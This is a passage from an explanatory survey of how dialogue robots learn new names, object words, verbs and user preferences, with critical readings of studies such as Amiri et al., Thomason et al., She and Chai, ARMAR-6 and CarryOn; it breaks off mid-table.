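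The count has to exceed Δ, so a robot with four items and four recipients acts on the fifth fluctuation. It then adds an item or a recipient, whichever is likelier to be missing, even if neither is very likely. This keeps the conversation from going on indefinitely, but noise in a corridor can make the robot add an entry by mistake. If it keeps mishearing "Ellen", its entropy will rise and fall much as it does for Nate.

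### How the robot learned about Nate

In a transcript from Amiri and colleagues, a participant told their robot, "Get me coffee". The parser's vocabulary lacked the word "get", so the software guessed at random that Alice wanted a hamburger. The robot asked what it should bring, and the participant said coffee. The robot's belief was now divided between coffee and the hamburger, so it asked whether to deliver a hamburger, and the participant said no.

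The robot then asked who the item was for. The participant had already said "me", but the robot didn't know that word either. The participant answered "Nate", which the robot misheard as "Ellen". It asked whether the delivery was for Ellen, and the participant said no. The robot said that it didn't seem to know this person and asked the participant to write the name. The participant wrote "Nate", and the robot added him to its knowledge base and to the parser's word list.

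The robot then asked again who the delivery was for, whether it was for Nate, and what it should bring. By the time it set off, the participant had asked for coffee and given Nate's name three times each. The questions repeat because, after adding an entry, the software builds new POMDPs that include it, and the robot has to become confident again.

By the simplified calculation above, one rejected name should have been far too little evidence to add anybody. The transcript doesn't include the probabilities, so it is unclear which of the two rules led the robot to add Nate. In Amiri and colleagues' other worked example, the robot took much longer to add a name. A user wanted a pop delivered to Dennis, and the robot added him only at turn 8, after more than five fluctuations.

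In the conversation about Nate, the robot's confusion began with the word "get", before anyone mentioned him. The fluctuation counter doesn't record the source of confusion, so an unfamiliar verb can contribute to the robot's decision that a person is missing.

Asking for the name in writing was a good idea, because typing avoids the speech recogniser. If the participant had typed "Ellen", the robot could have looked up the name and found her existing entry. But the published algorithm doesn't include this lookup, and the robot decides to add an entry before it asks for the name.

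### How well it worked

Amiri and colleagues first ran 3,000 simulated conversations to compare their system with two simpler versions, one that used only the probability of a missing name and one that used only the number of fluctuations. The F1 scores below reflect both wrong additions and missed ones.

| Size of knowledge base | Both signals | Probability only | Fluctuations only |
|---|---|---|---|
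| 17 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 26 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 37 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Using both signals worked best at every size, so each adds information that the other lacks. But the F1 score dropped to 0.62 with six items and six recipients, and a real office floor has many more of both. With longer lists, the simulated robot was less likely to recognise a word and tended to stop asking questions too early. The F1 score doesn't show whether the robot mostly added wrong names or mostly missed new ones. This matters in an office, because a missed name inconveniences one user, while a wrong entry stays in the records.

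Twelve students then tried the physical robot. They chose from seven items and seven recipients. The robot knew only five of each, so about 49% of the possible requests included something unknown to it. (The paper gives 49% as the share that did *not* need a new entry, but its formula, 1 − 5/7 × 5/7, gives the share that did.) Each student made one request to the learning robot and one to a robot with a fixed knowledge base, in random order.

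On a scale from 0 to 4, the students rated the learning robot as less frustrating (1.50 against 2.17) and said they would be more willing to use it in future (2.50 against 1.75). Both differences were significant at the 0.1 level, so differences this large would arise by chance less than one time in ten if the two robots were equally good. Researchers more often use one in twenty. The differences in how easy the task was and how well the robot understood people were not significant. Testing four survey questions at the 0.1 level would produce at least one false positive about one time in three if the questions were independent.

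The fixed robot was also a weak baseline, because it could never deliver to anyone missing from its list. A learning robot therefore had a large advantage even if some of the names it added were wrong.

An online experiment with 103 people compared Amiri and colleagues' system with a stronger baseline, which always added an entry after eight turns. Their system needed fewer turns and succeeded more often, again at the 0.1 level, but the survey scores didn't differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too simple, or that online workers care less about their ratings than people standing next to a robot do. Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that the two signals work better than a fixed rule on short lists, but little evidence about how well they would work in an office of fifty people.

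### Names that fail every time

Real speech recognisers tend to keep failing on the same names, whereas the calculations above treat each mishearing as independent. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by a researcher who was preparing to demonstrate a robot that interviews patients. The robot asked for the user's name and repeatedly failed to understand the names of the researcher and several international colleagues. The researcher tried various pronunciations, but none worked. They laughed about it at first, then found it frustrating that they couldn't use their real names.

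A robot that treats repeated recognition failures as evidence that a name is new can't tell a stranger from a colleague whose name it consistently mishears, even if she has been in its records for years. Her repeating the name adds no real information, but the software counts each failure as further evidence that she is missing from those records.

Engineers can give a speech recogniser a list of names to listen for. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, tested this on recordings, not robots. On company earnings calls, OpenAI's Whisper recogniser had an error rate of 18.7% on names, acronyms and specialist terms, against 12.7% on other words. With one of the two methods tested, listing the right words cut the 18.7% to 9.8%. But when the list held 250 other words instead, the error rate rose to 29.0%, mostly because the recogniser inserted listed words that nobody had said.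 With the other method, it was 22.0%.

An office robot that listens for the names on the staff list would probably show the same pattern. It would recognize those names better, but it would be more likely to mishear a name missing from the list, such as "Nate", as one of them. This can make missing names harder to detect.

A robot could also compare the sound of the word with stored names before concluding that it is new. *KeyASRBench* (2026) says that Apple does something similar for a voice assistant, retrieving names from a user's personal data that sound like the recogniser's output. Apple reports that this removed 73.6% of the errors on names. A robot could use the same comparison to treat "Kristina" as a likely mishearing of "Christina" and "Nate" as a likely new name, without waiting for five fluctuations.

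### Looking things up before asking

Robots built on language models can search their own records. *SG-CoT* (2026) describes a planner in which a language model looks up objects in a scene graph, a stored map of the objects in a place and their relationships. The model is instructed to base its decisions on what the search returns. It can then act, ask the user a question or report that the object is absent. The robot can therefore say immediately that an object isn't in its records, but the object may be missing from the graph simply because the robot hasn't seen it yet.

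Without such a procedure, these models often go along with impossible requests. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs of indoor scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as they stood. Some asked for something that wasn't there, such as "Give me the rubber duck" in a scene without a duck. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions, and a Gemini model designed for robots held back on only 16.5%. Better prompting raised the robot model's score to 93.6%. Every instruction called for holding back, so that score doesn't measure how often the prompted model would also refuse a reasonable request. The models planned from still images and had no memory of earlier conversations, so this isn't a direct test of a robot that keeps records.

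A household robot can also ask about gaps in its knowledge before they cause a failure. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), users wear smart glasses that share their view with the robot. The software works out what the robot would need to know about an object to help with it later, compares this with what it has stored, and asks about one gap at a time. While someone pours coffee, it might ask whose mug that is. Both can see the object, so the robot doesn't have to work out what the user is talking about from a sound alone. In a study with 18 people tidying a simulated home, 11 preferred this to being asked afterwards or having to decide for themselves what to teach. The study compared the effort of teaching, so it doesn't establish whether the stored answers were correct.

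### What one conversation can change

Amiri and colleagues' method checks whether a name is missing from the robot's list. It doesn't check whether the new entry is correct or whether the user is allowed to add one. If the participant had typed "Naet" by mistake, or "Batman" for fun, the robot would have added that instead, and a yes to the final confirmation wouldn't have revealed that the name was false.

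A single conversation can change the knowledge base for every user. The robot adds the new name to its list of possible recipients and may suggest it to the next user who mumbles. The extra name also makes other requests slightly harder to interpret. If a robot carries five items, an imaginary recipient such as Batman adds five possible deliveries that the robot has to rule out in later conversations with other users.

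The chatbot in *Lexical Acquisition through Implicit Confirmations over Multiple Dialogues* (Ono, Takeda and colleagues, 2017) guesses the category of an unfamiliar food and works the guess into a remark, such as "Japanese food is healthy, isn't it?" It then estimates from the user's reply whether the guess was right. It stores the category only if its confidence, calculated from the combined replies of different users, is high enough. In a test with 98 people and 20 food terms, about 70% of the categories it accepted after one reply were correct. With replies from five users and a very strict threshold, almost all the accepted categories were correct, but the chatbot accepted only 17.5% of the correct categories.

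That trade-off suits a chatbot with thousands of users, who will mention most foods again. It would work badly for Nate, who might be the only one ordering his coffee. A robot that waited for five colleagues to confirm his name could take months to learn it. For names, an office robot might do better to check the staff directory, which lists the people who work there.

Even a correct entry contains little information. `recipient(nate)` means that Nate can receive deliveries, but the robot still has to find out which room he is in, whereas CoBot got a room number with every name it learned. For a new item, a user can add the word "tea" to the robot's knowledge base in one conversation, but the robot still won't be able to recognise a box of tea on a shelf.

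## Learning words for properties of objects and for actions

To use a word like "red", "heavy" or "rattling", a robot has to judge whether the word applies to each object it encounters, including ones nobody has described to it. An action word such as "boil" poses a similar problem, because the robot may have to boil water in a different kitchen from the one where it learned the word.

### Connecting "rattling" to a sound

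Thomason and colleagues' 2019 study used sensor data that a robot arm had collected from 32 household objects. *Jointly Improving Parsing and Perception for Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the process in more detail. The arm grasped, lifted, held, lowered, dropped, pushed and pressed each object, and performed this sequence five times per object. A microphone recorded the sound, the joints measured the effort, and a camera captured colour and shape. This gave 18 combinations of an action and a type of reading, such as the sound of a drop or the effort of a lift.

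At this stage, the recordings have no words attached. Once people have said which objects rattle and which don't, the software trains 18 small classifiers for "rattling", one for each combination. Many of them will be useless, since an object's colour reveals nothing about whether it rattles. The software therefore hides one labelled object at a time, checks whether each classifier can label it correctly from the others, and gives more weight to the classifiers that do well. To judge a new object, each classifier votes +1 for yes or −1 for no:

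score = Σ weight × vote

Suppose the drop-sound classifier has a weight of 0.8, the lifting-effort classifier 0.3 and the colour classifier 0.1. If the drop-sound classifier votes yes and the other two vote no, the score is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4. Because the score is above zero, the robot decides that the object rattles, without having been told that rattling is a sound.

For a phrase like "a heavy mug", the robot multiplies its confidence that an object is heavy by its confidence that the object is a mug. In an example from the 2020 paper, these are 0.7 and 0.8 for one object, which gives 0.56, and 0.4 and 0.1 for another, which gives 0.04. The robot then rescales the results to add up to 1, so the first object has a 93% probability of being the right one.

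The rescaling assumes that the object the user wants is among the robot's candidates. If the heavy mug were missing from them and the two best candidates scored only 0.04 and 0.003, the better one would still get 93%. The multiplication also treats the two words as independent, although a heavy mug weighs less than a light suitcase.

### Asking about objects within reach

Users provide the labels, and the robot chooses which ones to ask for. This is called active learning. In opportunistic active learning, the robot asks during a task about whatever objects are nearby, and its questions may be unrelated to the request. In *Robots that Learn to Communicate through Natural Human Dialog*, Yedidsion gives the example of a robot asked to fetch a green bottle. It might ask whether a nearby object is green, which could help immediately, or whether it is red, which could only help later. In an earlier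 experiment by the Texas group, a robot that asked more of these questions was more accurate, and people rated it as more fun to interact with.

The 2020 system asks up to three such questions in a conversation, starting with words from the request. It chooses a word at random, with these probabilities:

P(word) = (1 − K(word)) / Σ (1 − K(each candidate word))

K is the robot's average confidence about whether the word applies to the distant objects it may have to choose from. If K is 0.9 for "yellow" and 0 for "rattling", the robot asks about "rattling" 91% of the time. While its confidence about the nearby objects is below 0.7, it asks the user to show it an example. Above 0.7, it points to the object it is least sure of and asks whether the word applies.

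Thomason and colleagues demonstrated the method on a physical robot. An experimenter asked it to move a rattling container from a lounge to Bob's office. The robot didn't know "rattling", so it asked whether the word described a property of objects and whether it meant the same as "empty". The experimenter then held up a full pill jar and a container half full of beans as examples of things that rattle, and a water bottle as an example of something that doesn't. The robot drove to the lounge, picked out the rattling container and took it to Bob's office. In the online experiment, a question like the one about "empty" taught the system that "tall" meant the same as "long".

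This was a single demonstration by a member of the team, so it doesn't show how often the method works. Three examples are very few for working out which of 18 classifiers to trust. The robot already had recordings of the containers in the lounge. It would have had to handle an unfamiliar container to tell whether the container rattled.

### Whether the new words helped

Both studies tested the method online, with Mechanical Turk workers and a simulated robot. They compared an untrained system with one that had learned object words and another that had also retrained its parser. The table gives the average number of clarification questions in conversations that reached the correct task. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained system in the same study.

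| Task | 2019: untrained | 2019: object words | 2019: object words and parser | 2020: untrained | 2020: object words | 2020: object words and parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a room | 3.02 | 4.05 | 1.35 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Deliver an object | 6.81 | 8.16 | 7.50 | 13.3 | 11.0* | 10.9* |
| Move an object between rooms | 22.3 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 16.5 | 14.1* | 16.3 |

On the walking task in the 2019 study, where the robot only had to go to a room, the average number of questions fell from 3.02 to 1.35, but the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Thomason and colleagues point out that few people finished their tasks correctly. On average, 42% completed the walking task, 39% the delivery and 9.5% the task of moving an object between rooms.

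In 2019, the system that had learned object words without retraining its parser asked slightly more questions than the untrained one on every task. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the new vocabulary made some sentences ambiguous. Once the robot has learned "can" as a word for a metal container, its parser has two ways to read the first word of "can you bring me...", and it has not been retrained to choose between them. This is plausible, but none of the increases was significant, so they may be due to chance.

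The 2020 paper reports a new experiment, so its results can't directly confirm the earlier figures. The researchers had changed the conversation rules, for example by letting users scroll through pictures of the possible answers when the robot got stuck. They also used the parser from the final round of training, which they had rejected in 2019 because it overfitted.

Learning object words now reduced the number of questions in both tasks that involved an object, even without retraining the parser, which was almost the reverse of the earlier pattern. This counts against the "can" explanation, or at least suggests that the problem was small. Retraining the parser as well made little difference to deliveries and seemed to undo the gain in moving objects. Thomason and colleagues think the retraining made the robot worse at interpreting descriptions of objects, but those two groups had only 21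 and 15 people, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The fall in questions for deliveries is the most reliable result in the table. The result for moving objects (14.1) is only just significant (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence for one of six comparisons.

User ratings also differed between the studies. In the 2019 study, people rated their willingness to use such a robot from 1 to 7. The system with both kinds of learning scored higher than the untrained one for navigation (3.76 against 3.09), delivery (3.87 against 3.20) and moving objects (3.93 against 3.37). All three differences were significant, but they aren't independent, because each person did all three tasks. All the averages were below the neutral score of 4.

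The abstract of the 2020 paper reports higher usability ratings, but none of the increases was significant. The increases were similar in size to those in 2019, though, and came from smaller groups, because the researchers only counted people who had completed the right task. The ratings therefore give modest support to the idea that people prefer the trained robot. The evidence that it needs to ask fewer questions comes mainly from deliveries.

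Of the 22 new words for properties in the 2020 experiment, eight were not useful because their classifiers gave the same answer for every object. The other 14 classifiers agreed well with the majority of human labels.

### Learning an action by its result

A robot could learn "boil the water" as a list of movements, but the list would fail in a kitchen with the kettle in a different place. She and Chai (2017), in *Interactive Learning of Grounded Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication*, instead represent a verb by the change it brings about. A person demonstrates the action, and the software compares the world before and after. If the water is now hot, "boil" gets a goal roughly like this:

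`Status(water, TempHigh)`

A planning program can then find a way to reach that goal in another kitchen. A verb can have several possible goals, from very specific to very general, and the software picks the one that best fits the situation.

A demonstration also changes things that aren't part of the verb's meaning. In one of She and Chai's examples, the person boils water and then puts the pot on a heat pad. The robot asks whether it should always put things on a heat pad after boiling them, and the person says it doesn't have to. Without that question, the robot might have learned that "boil" includes putting the pot on a heat pad.

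The robot can also ask which object a word refers to ("I see a silver object, is that the pot?") or ask about something its sensors may have missed ("Is the microwave door open?"). It uses reinforcement learning to learn when to ask. The robot loses 1 point for a yes-or-no question if the answer is yes, 2 if the answer is no, and 6.5 for an open question, and it gains 100 for a successful result. The penalty for open questions is based on a study in which people asked yes-or-no questions about 6.5 times as often as open ones.

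She and Chai tested this on 979 commands from kitchens and living rooms, each paired with a correct sequence of actions. They used 200 commands to teach the robot when to ask questions, 600 to teach it 75 verbs, and the rest to test it. There was no physical robot. A program played the user, and the researchers simulated sensors of varying quality. The scores below compare the list of changes the robot planned with the list of correct ones. Each score is the number of changes on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so a perfect score is 1.

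| Simulated sensors | Learning from demonstrations only | Learning with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.426 | 0.468 |
| Fairly reliable | 0.273 | 0.431 |
| Less reliable | 0.168 | 0.411 |
| Random | 0.163 | 0.347 |

Questions helped most when the sensors were poor. Even with random sensors, the system that asked questions did better than the other system did with fairly reliable ones, probably because the simulated user had access to the true state of the room, so its answers could replace the sensor readings. Real people may not know whether the microwave door is open, and may not want to walk over and check.

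The learned strategy also asked fewer questions than a hand-written one that kept asking until it ran out of yes-or-no questions. With fairly reliable sensors, it asked an average of 4.7 questions while learning a verb and 3.7 while carrying out a command, compared with 7.8 and 6.8 for the hand-written strategy, and its results were at least as good. But the best score in the table is below 0.5, so the robot's plans often differed from the correct ones. The researchers also gave the software a fixed list of facts it could use to describe the world, so if the list has nothing about germs, the robot can't learn to disinfect a surface, however many demonstrations it sees or questions it asks.

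### Whose cup is it?

Recent work on household robots has moved from general words like "red" to facts about particular belongings. When someone says "bring me my cup", a modern vision model can recognise the cups, but it can't determine from the image which one belongs to the speaker.

A robot can sometimes work out who owns an object by watching people use it. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, used a four-legged Spot robot that records who does what with which object. When someone asks for "Simba's backpack", a language model uses these records to classify objects as belonging to one person, shared or without a clear owner. Drinking from a mug counts as stronger evidence than holding it. The researchers tested five kinds of navigation task in one office, with ten runs of each. The robot succeeded in nine or ten runs of every task, where success meant getting within a metre of the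 target or, for one task, only reaching a room. The system also correctly answered 84% of 30 questions about who owned what in three hours of sitcom footage. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers deliberately swapped identities in the data at a rate of 50%.

Watching who uses an object is a less reliable way to learn who owns it when people borrow things. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) let the robot ask about ownership when it is unsure. A language model gives each person in the home a score from 0 to 1, based on their role in the family, who has used the object, and the robot's current estimates for similar or nearby objects. The researchers use objects with known owners to choose a cut-off that a true owner should reach at least 80% of the time. The robot treats everyone who reaches the cut-off as a plausible owner and uses their scores to decide whether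 to ask. For a shared object, the calculation uses only the highest-scoring true owner, so the method guarantees only that the list will include at least one of the owners 80% of the time, although Hashimoto and colleagues state the guarantee as if it covered all of them.

In a simulated home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects, the system identified the exact owner or owners of an object 98.8% of the time. Part of this accuracy comes from the answers to its questions, since it could ask as many questions as there were objects. It mistakenly assigned one of the son's cups to his mother. The system uses its guesses about some objects as evidence about others, so a few mistakes can reinforce one another and look like a consistent pattern.

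In the EgoAsk experiment with smart glasses, Hu and colleagues also measured the effort of teaching such facts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know averaged 4.67 when people decided for themselves what to teach, 2.87 when the robot asked questions after the tidying, and 2.72 when it asked them during the tidying. People who answered afterwards had to think back more to what they had done with each object. There was weaker evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive. Overall workload was about the same in all three conditions.

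The robot's questions make it easier to decide what to teach, but teaching still takes effort. The participants never saw the robot use what they had taught it, because the study left out that part of the system. One participant complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had stored: "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered."

### When two people mean different things by "clean"

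Suppose Dana and Ellen share an office robot. Dana calls a mug clean if someone has rinsed it, even if it has a tea stain. Ellen calls it clean only if someone has washed it with soap. When Dana asks the robot to clean a desk, she wants it to wipe around the papers, but Ellen wants it to clear them away.

The 2020 Texas system gives each word a single meaning. When people disagree about whether a word applies to an object, such as the mug, the system uses the majority's answer. If there is a tie, the object gets no label. If five colleagues agreed with Dana, the robot would keep bringing Ellen stained mugs no matter how often she objected.

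Majority voting makes sense for a word like "yellow". In the 2020 experiment, seven people said that a plain yellow mustard container wasn't yellow, and nine said it was. The seven were probably careless or confused, and the vote corrected their mistake. But the software can't distinguish a mistake from a different meaning, so it would also overrule seven people who had stricter standards of cleanliness than the majority.

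This system would handle "clean" poorly even if everyone agreed on the word's meaning. The robot judges a mug by recordings it made earlier, which don't change when somebody drinks from the mug. If Ellen correctly calls a mug clean on Monday and dirty on Tuesday, the software counts this as a disagreement about the mug.

She and Chai's design is better suited to the desk. It can store two goals for "clean", a wiped surface and an empty desk. The robot can also ask "Should the papers be on the desk?", and the answer would tell it which goal to use for that request. However, it doesn't take into account who is speaking when it chooses between goals, so it could choose the wrong one for Dana the next day. A goal also specifies only the result, so putting the papers in the bin would satisfy the goal of an empty desk just as well as putting them in a drawer.

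EgoAsk comes closest to what Dana and Ellen need, because it records whom a fact concerns and when it applies. Hu and colleagues designed it for facts about objects, but its records could also hold "When Dana asks for a clean desk, leave the papers where they are" and a different entry for Ellen. The robot would have to recognise who was speaking. It should also read the entry back before using it, as Hu and colleagues recommend, so that Dana can say whether she meant every desk or only her own.

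Even if the robot learns what each person means by a word, it may still need someone else's permission to carry out a request. If Ellen asks it to clean Dana's desk, and by "clean" she means removing the papers, the robot may need to ask Dana first because the papers are hers.

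## Learning kept as notes, examples and corrections in robots built on language models

Nobody has to teach a robot built on a large language model that "java" can mean coffee. When Huh and colleagues asked their humanoid to throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad, they didn't have to explain "gone bad" either. But if Dana asks for "the usual", somebody still has to tell the robot that this means black tea in the blue mug.

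Dana can explain that in one sentence, and the model can act on it straight away. It is harder to make sure the robot still has that sentence next week. With a frozen model, the software has to save what Dana said and later include it in the right prompts, which are the text and images it gives the model for each request.

### Saving a corrected example

Bärmann, Kartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction & Large Language Models*, saved users' corrections as examples for the robot's language model to imitate. The robot, a humanoid called ARMAR-6, works in a laboratory kitchen in Karlsruhe. The model controls it by writing short commands in Python. The software runs each command and adds the result to a transcript, which also includes what the user says. The model receives the updated transcript before writing the next command.

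In one demonstration, a user asked for juice and the robot brought it. The user then asked for a cup, and the robot made a second trip. The user thanked it and said, "next time, can you do this both at once? You have two hands". The model then called a learning function, which sent the whole transcript to another language model and prompted it to identify the problem, then say what the robot should do next time, and finally write an improved transcript. In this version, the robot picks up the juice with its left hand and the cup with its right, then hands over both. The software saved the improved transcript for use with similar requests.

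The saved transcript starts with the user's real request for juice, but the model invented the rest, including the user's comment that this was much quicker. Anyone who reads the robot's memory to find out what it did would need to know that such entries are not logs. The invented transcripts are still useful, because when the researchers saved the originals instead, with the mistakes and complaints left in, the robot often repeated the mistakes.

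To find relevant examples, the software converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Multiplying two embeddings together (as a dot product) gives a high number if the sentences are similar. The software adds up the embeddings of the user's recent instructions, giving less weight to older ones:

e = E(latest) + 0.6 × E(previous) + 0.36 × E(the one before) + …

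It then compares e with every instruction in each stored transcript. Each transcript's score is its best match, and the highest-scoring transcripts go into the prompt. The calculation uses only the words of the instructions, not the speaker's identity, so nothing in it prevents the robot from applying one person's private meaning for a word when someone else uses that word.

ARMAR-6 often generalised well from one correction, but not reliably. After the lesson about juice, it used both hands when a user asked for something to drink at the table. When the user asked for milk, it went back to using one hand and needed a second correction. Later, the user asked it to "serve" a drink. The robot used both hands but gave the drink to the user, who explained that "serve" means putting the drink on the table. The robot got this right from then on.

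In another demonstration, the user wanted to clean the top of the fridge and told the robot to always bring a ladder for high surfaces. The robot then brought the ladder for the top of the dishwasher and for cereal that belonged on the top shelf, but not for the kitchen counter. The robot learned less well when the user said it could drive faster from the table to the workbench. The software saved a correct example, but the robot kept to its normal speed. After a second correction, it applied the lesson too broadly, speeding up both on that route and on a route to the workbench from a different starting point.

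Bärmann and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls to measure the effect of learning. A person watched and could correct the robot after each attempt. The table shows the hardest set of tests, with ten runs of each of six unfamiliar instructions.

| | GPT-4, no learning | GPT-4, learning | GPT-3.5, no learning | GPT-3.5, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without help | 78.3% | 85.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
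| Succeeded, including after corrections | 91.7% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| Average corrections per success | 0.55 | 0.16 | 1.29 | 0.28 |

Learning clearly helped GPT-3.5, the weaker model. With GPT-4, it added only four unaided successes in 60 runs, which could be due to chance. GPT-4 also wrote the improved transcripts for both models, so GPT-3.5 was learning partly from a more capable model and not just from the user. Each instruction came up ten times with the objects rearranged, so these figures mostly measure how well the robot handles a request that somebody has already corrected.

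No person checks an improved transcript before the robot starts using it. The software discards the transcript if the user hadn't just spoken, if the model found no problem, or if it is identical to the original. These rules wouldn't catch a transcript based on a misunderstanding of the user. Bärmann and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve each transcript first, but point out that most users can't read code.

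### Keeping a profile of each user

A user can read a profile more easily than a transcript. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, built a system that keeps a text file for each person, with lines such as

`diet: vegetarian; does not eat meat`

A language model reads these files, splits each request into steps and passes the steps to a frozen VLA, which moves the robot arm. If a vegetarian says "Make me a sandwich", the model plans toast, lettuce and toast.

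The system's planning model can save a preference to the user's profile during the conversation, and after each plan ends, another program reads the dialogue and adds anything missing. Both have instructions to save only facts that will still be true in future conversations. For example, when a user called Bob says that he takes his charger everywhere, even to the gym, and that he has to leave by five today, the profile records the charger habit but not the deadline. Likewise, "always cook 2 eggs from now on" should be saved, but "I don't want meat today" should not.

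These examples are easy because they contain phrases like "today" and "from now on", which people often leave out. If Bob says only "no ham, thanks", the model has to guess whether he has given up ham or just doesn't want it this time, and the model's guess will then be stored in the profile as a fact.

When a user changes their mind, the system replaces the old preference with the new one, and if they withdraw a preference, it deletes the line. Wang and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm and sandwiches made from toast, lettuce and ham, and counted how many of the steps sent to the robot were right for the user.

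| What the system had to go on | Correct steps |
|---|---|
| Full instructions in the request | 24 of 24 |
| A preference from an earlier conversation | 24 of 24 |
| A preference that the user had since revised | 20 of 24 |

The first two rows show that the system can remember a preference after a restart, even when the earlier conversation included unrelated remarks. The four errors in the last row suggest that revising a preference is harder than remembering one. But this evidence is weak, because a sandwich takes three or four steps, so 24 steps make only six to eight sandwiches, and a single misunderstanding could spoil several steps. Even if every step were independent, two equally reliable conditions would split four errors this unevenly about one time in nine by chance. The count also measures only whether the plan was right, not whether the robot made the sandwich.

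In another test, the robot packed a bag for activities such as running or commuting. It chose from a cap, a cup, an umbrella, a charger and a towel, based on the person's habits and the weather where they lived. All 16 steps were correct when the system knew the person's habits, compared with 16 of 20 when it had to rely on common sense. With two people's profiles stored, 16 of 18 steps were correct. The software puts everybody's profile into the prompt and tells the model to use only the profile of the person asking. Two errors are too few to show that the model mixed up the profiles, but they stay separate only if the model follows that instruction.

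CarryOn is stricter about the locations of objects. If the robot looks in a remembered place and finds it empty, the software rejects any new plan that doesn't also correct the record. In one simulated test, the researchers moved objects without updating the memory. The system saved the new location and removed the old one in 76 of 88 requests that named the object. In a demonstration on the real arm, the robot lifted a lid that should have covered a carrot, found meat, corrected its record and declined to serve the vegetarian user. (A separate shield against collisions works the same way whatever the profile contains.)

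The software can enforce such corrections because the camera provides evidence that a record is wrong. But no camera can show that Bob has started eating meat again, so the outdated preference stays in his profile until he mentions the change. He may not realise that the robot is still acting on something he said months ago.

### Learning what to forget

A robot that saves everything eventually has too much to search. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) gave ARMAR-7, a newer Karlsruhe robot, a memory that deletes most of what it records and learns from users what to keep. The robot uses this memory to answer questions about the past, such as where it put somebody's keys.

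The memory is organised as a tree, with snapshots of what the robot saw and did at the bottom and summaries of longer periods above them. Every entry has a default lifetime, for instance 15 minutes for a raw observation or a day for a summary of one goal. When an entry expires, a language model compares it with a list of rules in plain English and gives it a relevance score, α:

new expiry time = old expiry time + α × default lifetime

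A summary with a lifetime of one day and a score of 3 gets three more days. If the score is 0, the software deletes the entry and leaves a short placeholder. The model can also make an entry permanent.

The rules come from users' complaints. During a several-week trial, someone asked ARMAR-7 which people it had met. It could say only that it had met at least one human. The user replied, "that would have been important", and the software passed this on to the model that maintains the rules. When somebody asked again later, the robot answered that it had met Leonard in the kitchen on December 23. In the tests on recordings, the rules also required the robot to remember when it had come across valuable items such as keys.

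The researchers tested the system on 20.5 hours of recordings from the robot, using 50 pairs of questions. They timed the first question in each pair so that the details needed to answer it would probably have expired. The robot then received an automated instruction always to remember that kind of detail, and later a similar question. Fully correct answers rose from 12% to 20%, and answers that were at least partly correct rose from 24% to 48%. The second answer was better than the first in 17 pairs and worse in 6. If the instruction had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about one time in thirty.

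The 70% increase in accuracy reported in the abstract is relative, and matches a rise from 20% to 34% in simulated household tasks. With longer simulated histories, accuracy rose only from 14% to 20%, and a version that couldn't learn from feedback got 22% of the second questions right. The feedback was also unusually helpful, because it named exactly what the next question would be about.

Forgetting did have some benefit. On the real recordings, a version that kept everything got 36% of the first questions fully right but only 22% of the second ones, when it had more memories to search. The version that forgot had almost the same accuracy overall and ended up with about half as many entries.

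Anybody can read these rules and correct them by hand. But Bärmann and colleagues warn that the model may invent or delete rules when it updates the list. Correcting a rule also won't bring back what the robot has already deleted. For example, if the robot wrongly decides that it needn't remember who took which medicine, it may lose days of records before someone fixes the rule.

### Correcting what the robot pays attention to

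Some corrections are about how the robot moves. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Shi, Hu and colleagues let people correct a robot aloud while it worked. One neural network chose the next step and put it into words, and another turned those words into movements. A spoken correction temporarily overrode the chosen step. The researchers later retrained the first network on the corrections so that it would choose better steps without help.

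General models can now follow such corrections without retraining. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot and gave it written advice phrased like speech while the robot moved barbecue food. The arm moved back 4.4 cm when asked to move backward and lifted 12.8 cm when asked for more clearance. But to learn from a correction, the software also has to work out what it means for the next task.

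*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX, which uses corrections to change the list of things that a robot arm takes into account when it plans a movement. These things are called features. Each one is a measurable property of a movement, such as how close it comes to a laptop, and each has a weight. The robot chooses the path with the highest score:

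score of a path = Σ weight × feature

Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take a path of length 10 that passes over a laptop, or a path of length 14 that goes around it. If length is the only feature and has a weight of −1, the paths score −10 and −14, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. Suppose a second feature, time spent near the laptop, is added with a weight of −5. If this time is 3 for the short path and 0 for the long one, the short path scores −10 − 15 = −25 and the long path still scores −14, so the robot goes around.

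When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model (GPT-4o) edits the robot's list of features in up to three ways. If the list doesn't cover the complaint, the model adds a feature and writes the code to calculate it. It then infers the intention behind the correction and may generalise a feature, in this case from the laptop to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to a bowl. The features' weights come from demonstrations, so somebody still has to show the robot some good movements.

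The researchers compared FLEX with systems that could only add features, systems that could only remove them, and a system that used a single prompt to have the model rewrite the whole list. In simple simulated worlds, they gave each system a faulty list and one correction, then scored the robot's behavior from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Edits needed | FLEX | Adding only | Removing only | Rewriting in one go |
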